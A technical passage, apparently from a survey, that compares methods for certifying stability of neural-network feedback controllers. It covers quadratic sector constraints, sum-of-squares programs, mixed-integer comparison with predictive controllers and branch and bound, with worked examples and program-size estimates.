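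A $V$ of degree four proves global stability for the other example, a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping. This model defines the next state implicitly, by an equation with $x^+$ on both sides. The framework can handle this because describing the model as a semialgebraic set only requires equations that $x$ and $x^+$ satisfy. Recurrent equilibrium networks, whose outputs also solve an implicit equation, fit into the framework for the same reason.

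Both examples also show why solver output needs the checks described earlier. The printed Gram matrices have a zero in the top left corner and entries of up to about $10^{-5}$ beside it. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has only zeros in that row, so neither matrix is exactly positive semidefinite as printed. The offending entries are tiny compared with the others, but an exact proof would have to set them to zero and verify the remaining conditions again.

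## Choosing between quadratic constraints, polynomial constraints and other verifiers

Sector and slope constraints suit tanh controllers on linear plants, and polynomial constraints suit small ReLU controllers and polynomial plants. The two approaches overlap, because a polynomial program of degree two is a quadratic-constraint program with a longer list of constraints. The table compares them and gives sizes for two states and 64 neurons.

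| Question | Sector and slope constraints | Polynomial constraints |
|---|---|---|
| How tight is the description? | It is approximate, because a sector usually allows a range of outputs for each input. | It is exact for ReLU, but a program of low degree may be unable to use all of it. |
| How large is the program? | It has 67 unknowns with sectors alone, since each neuron adds one multiplier. | Its Gram matrix has 67 rows at degree two and 2,278 at degree four, because products of variables become new rows. |
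| Which activations fit? | Tanh fits well, because its sector narrows as the input range shrinks. | ReLU fits well, because two inequalities and one equation define it. |
| Does it suit a linear plant? | Yes, because the change in $V$ is already quadratic. | Yes, but a higher degree is worth its cost only if a quadratic $V$ fails. |
| Does it suit a polynomial plant? | Mainly near the equilibrium, because each nonlinear term needs its own sector. | Yes, because the plant's equations enter the program unchanged. |
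| Discrete or continuous time? | Either, because the matrix has the same size in both. | Continuous time is usually cheaper, because discrete time multiplies the degrees of $V$ and the plant. |
| How does uncertainty enter? | Delays and unknown dynamics enter as quadratic constraints, which may need memory and a larger $V$. | Unknown parameters enter as extra variables, and $V$ can depend on them. |

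The division in the last row has exceptions. The stability theorem that Newton and Papachristodoulou use also covers constraints on integrals over time, so a polynomial program can include some constraints with memory. Korda allows disturbances whose permitted size depends on the state and the command, as long as polynomial inequalities describe the limits.

Tanh is still difficult for polynomial methods to handle. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* suggests enclosing it in a band of fixed width around the square-root substitute described earlier. The band is valid for every input, so it doesn't require propagating interval bounds through the layers. The largest gap between tanh and the substitute is about 0.044, so the band must extend at least that far on either side.

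This band alone cannot prove convergence to the equilibrium, because it allows an output of 0.044 when the input is zero. Adding the global sector $[0, 1]$ forces the output to zero there. But for inputs smaller than about 0.038, the two constraints together still allow the neuron to output zero, so they cannot certify a bias-free controller that has to stabilise an unstable plant. A local sector near the equilibrium would solve this, but it requires the interval bounds that the band was meant to avoid.

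### ReLU controllers for unstable plants

When a ReLU network without biases, a common type of controller, controls a linear plant that diverges without control, the choice of constraints determines whether a proof is possible. The function that always outputs zero satisfies every sector and slope constraint for the range $[0, 1]$, including the constraints across time steps, so a proof based on these constraints must also cover a loop in which every neuron is off. That loop is $x^+ = Ax$, which diverges, so the program is infeasible however small the region is.

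Korda's program has the same limitation at degree two, the degree used in all the experiments. As explained earlier, its inequalities cannot help in the quadratic terms, so only the equations $w(w - v) = 0$ remain, and $w = 0$ satisfies these for every $v$. If we set all neuron outputs to zero at both time steps, the program's conditions require a non-negative quadratic function to fall by at least $\|x\|^2$ at every step of $x^+ = Ax$, which is possible only if the plant is stable without a controller.

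Multiplying the inequalities together can remove the limitation without raising the degree. Take the plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ and the network

$$u = -0.8(w_1 - w_2), \qquad w_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad w_2 = \max(0, -x).$$

The network computes $u = -0.8x$, so the loop is $x^+ = 0.4x$. To prove this from the constraints, let $e = w_1 - w_2 - x$, which is zero for the true network. The two ReLU equations, $w_1(w_1 - x) = 0$ and $w_2(w_2 + x) = 0$, imply

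$$e^2 + w_1w_2 + (w_1 - x)(w_2 + x) = 0.$$

Both products are non-negative, so $e$ must be zero. For $V = x^2$, the decrease in one step is $0.84x^2 + 0.64xe - 0.64e^2$. Adding the expression above, which equals zero, gives

$$V - V' = 0.84x^2 + 0.64xe + 0.36e^2 + w_1w_2 + (w_1 - x)(w_2 + x).$$

The first three terms form a positive definite quadratic, since $0.84 \times 0.36 > 0.32^2$, so the loop is globally stable.

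A network of 64 ReLU neurons has 128 linear inequalities, and multiplying each pair of different inequalities gives 8,128 products. If $V$ depends only on the state, the solver's linear system takes about 0.5 GB, so a program with these products is practical at this size, but a degree-four program is not. Detailleur and colleagues include such products in their formulation. Networks with biases may not need these products, because a ReLU whose equilibrium input is away from zero is linear near the equilibrium, which narrows its sector.

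### What the pendulum comparison tests

The methods come closest to a direct comparison on the pendulum whose controller has 25 tanh neurons. Newton and Papachristodoulou certified a larger region than Pauli and colleagues did, and found no solution when they tried the methods of Yin and colleagues or Korda.

The result is weak evidence about which description of the network is better. Newton and Papachristodoulou described the activations with sector and slope constraints, as quadratic-constraint methods do, and one of the methods that failed, Korda's, is itself polynomial. Korda notes that this method cannot handle tanh without a further approximation.

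The gravity term does not explain the larger region either. Newton and Papachristodoulou bound it with a sector, while the smaller region is for a linearised pendulum. For angles up to 0.3 radians, the sector is only $[0, 0.015]$, and it includes the linear plant as a special case. Their proof therefore had to cover slightly more behaviour than a proof for the linear plant, which can only shrink the certified region.

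Three differences remain. The Lyapunov function had degree four instead of two. The multipliers could be polynomials, so constraints that are loose at the equilibrium could contribute. The analysis was in continuous time, whereas Newton and Papachristodoulou say that other methods rely on discretising the plant. The paper changes all of these at once. One could start to separate their effects by solving the same program with a quadratic $V$ and constant multipliers, then raising the degree of the multipliers, and finally that of $V$.

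The failures of the other methods are also hard to interpret, because Newton and Papachristodoulou do not give the input bounds or time step they used for those methods. They found a quadratic $V$ for this controller in a smaller box of states when they let the rod length vary, so a quadratic certificate exists near the equilibrium, at least in continuous time. If the controller has no biases and the linearised discrete-time loop is stable, the program of Yin and colleagues must also become feasible once its input bounds are small enough.

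The motor limit also needs checking. The printed model includes $-1 \le u \le 1$ as a constraint but doesn't specify what the motor does when the network commands more than 1 Nm. As printed, the proof covers only states where the command stays within that limit. Interval bounds on the output layer could confirm that it does so throughout the certified region.

The winning method gave a larger region in a test that its developers ran on one trained network. One test is not enough to establish how often this happens or how large the gain usually is, and the paper plots the regions without giving their areas. Korda's method, which the paper cites, can analyse polynomial plants in discrete time, although the paper's abstract claims that other methods cannot analyse such plants.

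### Why polynomial methods seem both expensive and scalable

Detailleur and colleagues chose the polynomial approach partly because Korda had shown that it scales to large networks. The network in their region-of-attraction example has only twelve ReLU neurons, and they leave the difficulty of solving large SDPs to future work. Both statements are correct because they refer to programs of different degree.

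The table gives the number of rows in a full Gram matrix. Each neuron appears at two time steps for the twelve-neuron network and once for the 500-neuron network, which is the largest with a single hidden layer that Korda reports on.

| Degree | 12 neurons, two states | 500 neurons, ten states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 511 |
| 4 | 378 | 130,816 |
| 6 | 3,654 | 22 million |

Korda used degree two for a 500-neuron network, and Detailleur and colleagues used degree six for a twelve-neuron one. Without sparsity, the twelve-neuron program would have a Gram matrix seven times as large as the 500-neuron program's. Doubling the number of variables roughly doubles the number of rows in the Gram matrix at degree two, but multiplies it by eight at degree six.

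If sparsity allows the program to be split along the layers, the size of each block depends mainly on the number of states and the widths of two neighbouring layers. Extra depth adds more blocks of the same size, so a network with many narrow layers can be manageable at degree four. With two states and layers of 50 neurons, however, a single block already has 5,356 rows and about five million coefficient equations.

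Even at degree two, solving time grows with the number of states. In Korda's experiments with ten neurons, it rose from 1.4 seconds for 30 states to 46 seconds for 50. Korda suggests that exploiting symmetries as well as sparsity could improve the scaling.

The reports that the method handles several hundred neurons are therefore accurate, but they apply to the version that needs the least computation. As shown above, that version cannot certify a bias-free ReLU controller for an unstable linear plant. The reports do not show that the richer programs used in the small examples would work at the same scale.

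### Comparing the network with a known controller

Engineers often train a network to imitate a controller that is known to be stable but takes too long to compute. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), Schwan, Jones and Kuhn verify such a network by computing the largest difference between its command and the original controller's, then checking whether the original controller can tolerate a disturbance of that size.

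A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU neuron exactly with one binary variable $\beta$. If the neuron's input lies between $\underline{v} < 0$ and $\bar{v} > 0$, the constraints are

$$w \ge 0, \quad w \ge v, \quad w \le v - \underline{v}(1 - \beta), \quad w \le \bar{v}\beta, \quad \beta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints reduce to $w = v \ge 0$ when $\beta = 1$, and to $w = 0$ and $v \le 0$ when $\beta = 0$. The solver first lets $\beta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program whose optimum bounds the answer. It then fixes binary variables one at a time and discards every branch whose bound rules out the optimum. Tight bounds on $v$ speed this up by letting the solver discard branches earlier.

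The original controller is usually model predictive control. Its optimality conditions also fit into a mixed-integer program, with one binary variable for each inequality in the control problem. Write $\psi_1$ for the original controller and $\psi_2$ for the network. The real loop is then

$$x^+ = Ax + B\psi_1(x) + B\big(\psi_2(x) - \psi_1(x)\big),$$

so the approximation error acts like a disturbance on the command.

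Schwan and colleagues tested this on an electrical power converter with two states. They trained a ReLU network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of a robust predictive controller designed for disturbances up to 0.1. The worst-case error was 0.073, below the 0.1 limit, so the controller's guarantee carries over to the network. The controller looks 20 steps ahead with six bounds per step, so it contributes at least 120 binary variables, more than the network's 100. The converter is also easy to stabilise, because the printed matrix $A$ has eigenvalues of magnitude 0.98 and is therefore stable without control.

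The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic stability. It ensures only that the state converges to a small set around the equilibrium and stays within its limits on the way. For example, $x^+ = 0.4x + d$ with $|d| \le 0.1$ converges to the interval $|x| \le 0.17$, but need not reach zero. If a separate local certificate covers a neighbourhood of this set, the two proofs together show convergence to the equilibrium.

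Schwan and colleagues also give a test for controllers without a robustness margin. It uses the predictive controller's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function and searches for a state where that cost fails to decrease enough. This cost is piecewise quadratic, so it is more flexible than $x^\top P x$, and using it avoids the search for $P$. But the resulting program has a nonconvex quadratic objective and can be considerably harder to solve. The test confirmed stability for another network, with a worst-case error of 0.24, on the same converter, but the inner estimate of the stable region was very conservative.

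Both tests need a suitable original controller, and their exact form needs a piecewise linear network, so a tanh network has to be approximated. The number of states also limits them. A first layer of 50 ReLU neurons can divide a two-dimensional state space into at most 1,276 regions, each with a different set of active neurons. The maximum rises to about 251,000 with four states and 18 million with six. Good pruning avoids visiting most regions but doesn't guarantee a short search.

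### Checking a learned Lyapunov function by branch and bound

The Lyapunov function can itself be a neural network. One program trains it, and another searches for states where it fails to decrease, which become new training data. Schwan and colleagues point out that this can be demanding, because every round needs a new search and the rounds are not guaranteed to end.

The search can divide the region into boxes and use bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the decrease of $V$ over each box. If the bound is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise the algorithm splits the box and computes a bound for each piece.

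The one-neuron loop $x^+ = 1.2x - 0.8\tanh(x)$ shows how splitting an interval can tighten a bound enough to prove that $V = |x|$ decreases. For $x > 0$ the next state is also positive, so $V$ decreases if $0.8\tanh(x) - 0.2x > 0$. On an interval $[l, r]$ of positive states, this expression is at least $0.8\tanh(l) - 0.2r$. For $[0.5, 3]$ the bound is $-0.23$, which is too low to show that $V$ decreases. Splitting the interval at 1.75 gives bounds of 0.02 and 0.15 on the two halves, so $V$ decreases on the whole interval.

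This procedure never finishes near the equilibrium because no interval that starts at zero passes. A positive bound requires $r < 4\tanh(l)$, so an interval can extend to at most about four times its lower end. A separate proof, such as a local SDP certificate, must cover a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

The main obstacle is the number of boxes rather than the size of the network, because bounding the network on one box takes little more work than evaluating it a few times. With 20 intervals per coordinate, two states require 400 boxes, six require 64 million, and twelve require about $4 \times 10^{15}$. Splitting only where the bounds fail reduces these numbers, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of states.

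Bound propagation can also support an SDP instead of replacing it. Newton and Papachristodoulou suggest combining their method with a modern network verifier, whose tighter neuron bounds would narrow the sectors without enlarging the program.

### A decision procedure

Before choosing a method, check that the linearised loop is stable if the network is differentiable at the equilibrium. Then work through these steps and stop at the first that gives a large enough certified region:

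1. For tanh and a nearly linear plant, use local sectors. Add tighter bounds or constraints with memory if they fail.
2. For ReLU and a linear plant, use local sectors if the biases keep the neurons' equilibrium inputs away from zero. Otherwise use the exact description at degree two, with products of inequalities.
3. For a polynomial plant and a few neurons, use polynomial constraints and raise the degree gradually.
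4. If these programs are too large or too loose and there are only a few states, use branch and bound, or compare a ReLU network with a known controller.
5. If there are many states, train a smaller controller and certify that instead.

For a 64-neuron tanh controller on a linear plant, sectors with one multiplier per neuron are a good starting point. With two states, each program has 67 unknowns, so searching over many input bounds takes little compute. If the certified region is too small, the first step is to tighten the neuron bounds, because this leaves the program the same size. The next is to add off-by-one constraints for a few neurons. Polynomials of degree two offer little here because tanh has no exact polynomial description, and a full program of degree four has over 900,000 equations. With only two or three states, branch and bound is a better next step.

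Suppose a ReLU network with four neurons controls a plant with two states and cubic dynamics in continuous time. With a $V$ of degree four in the state, the full Gram matrix for the decrease condition has 84 rows and the program has 924 coefficient equations, which an ordinary computer can handle. A quadratic $V$ with products of inequalities is a good first attempt, and the degree needs to be raised only if that fails. In discrete time, introducing the next state as separate variables keeps the degree low. Each plant parameter known only within limits adds a variable.

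For a controller with a single hidden layer of 4,000 neurons, a sector program might take about half an hour per input bound, based on extrapolating the Lipschitz timings given earlier. With several wide layers, the interval bounds may be too loose for any certificate. The quick eigenvalue test with the lower sector slopes can reveal this before the first long solve.

If the plant has only a few states, it is better to keep the neurons out of the SDP. One can choose a linear controller $Kx$ close to the network and use branch and bound to find a $\rho$ with $\|\pi(x) - Kx\| \le \rho\|x\|$ on the region. The stability program then contains only the state, the command and this one constraint, however large the network is. For $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ and $K = -0.8$, the next state satisfies $|x^+| \le (0.4 + \rho)|x|$, so any $\rho$ below 0.6 is enough for stability. The relative bound needs special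 care near the equilibrium, where bounds on the network's derivative can replace bounds on its output.

With ten or more states, this usually takes too many boxes. A practical alternative is to train a network with a few dozen neurons to imitate the large one, certify the small network and run it on the machine. Running the large network instead would require also proving that the two networks' commands never differ by more than the certified loop can tolerate.
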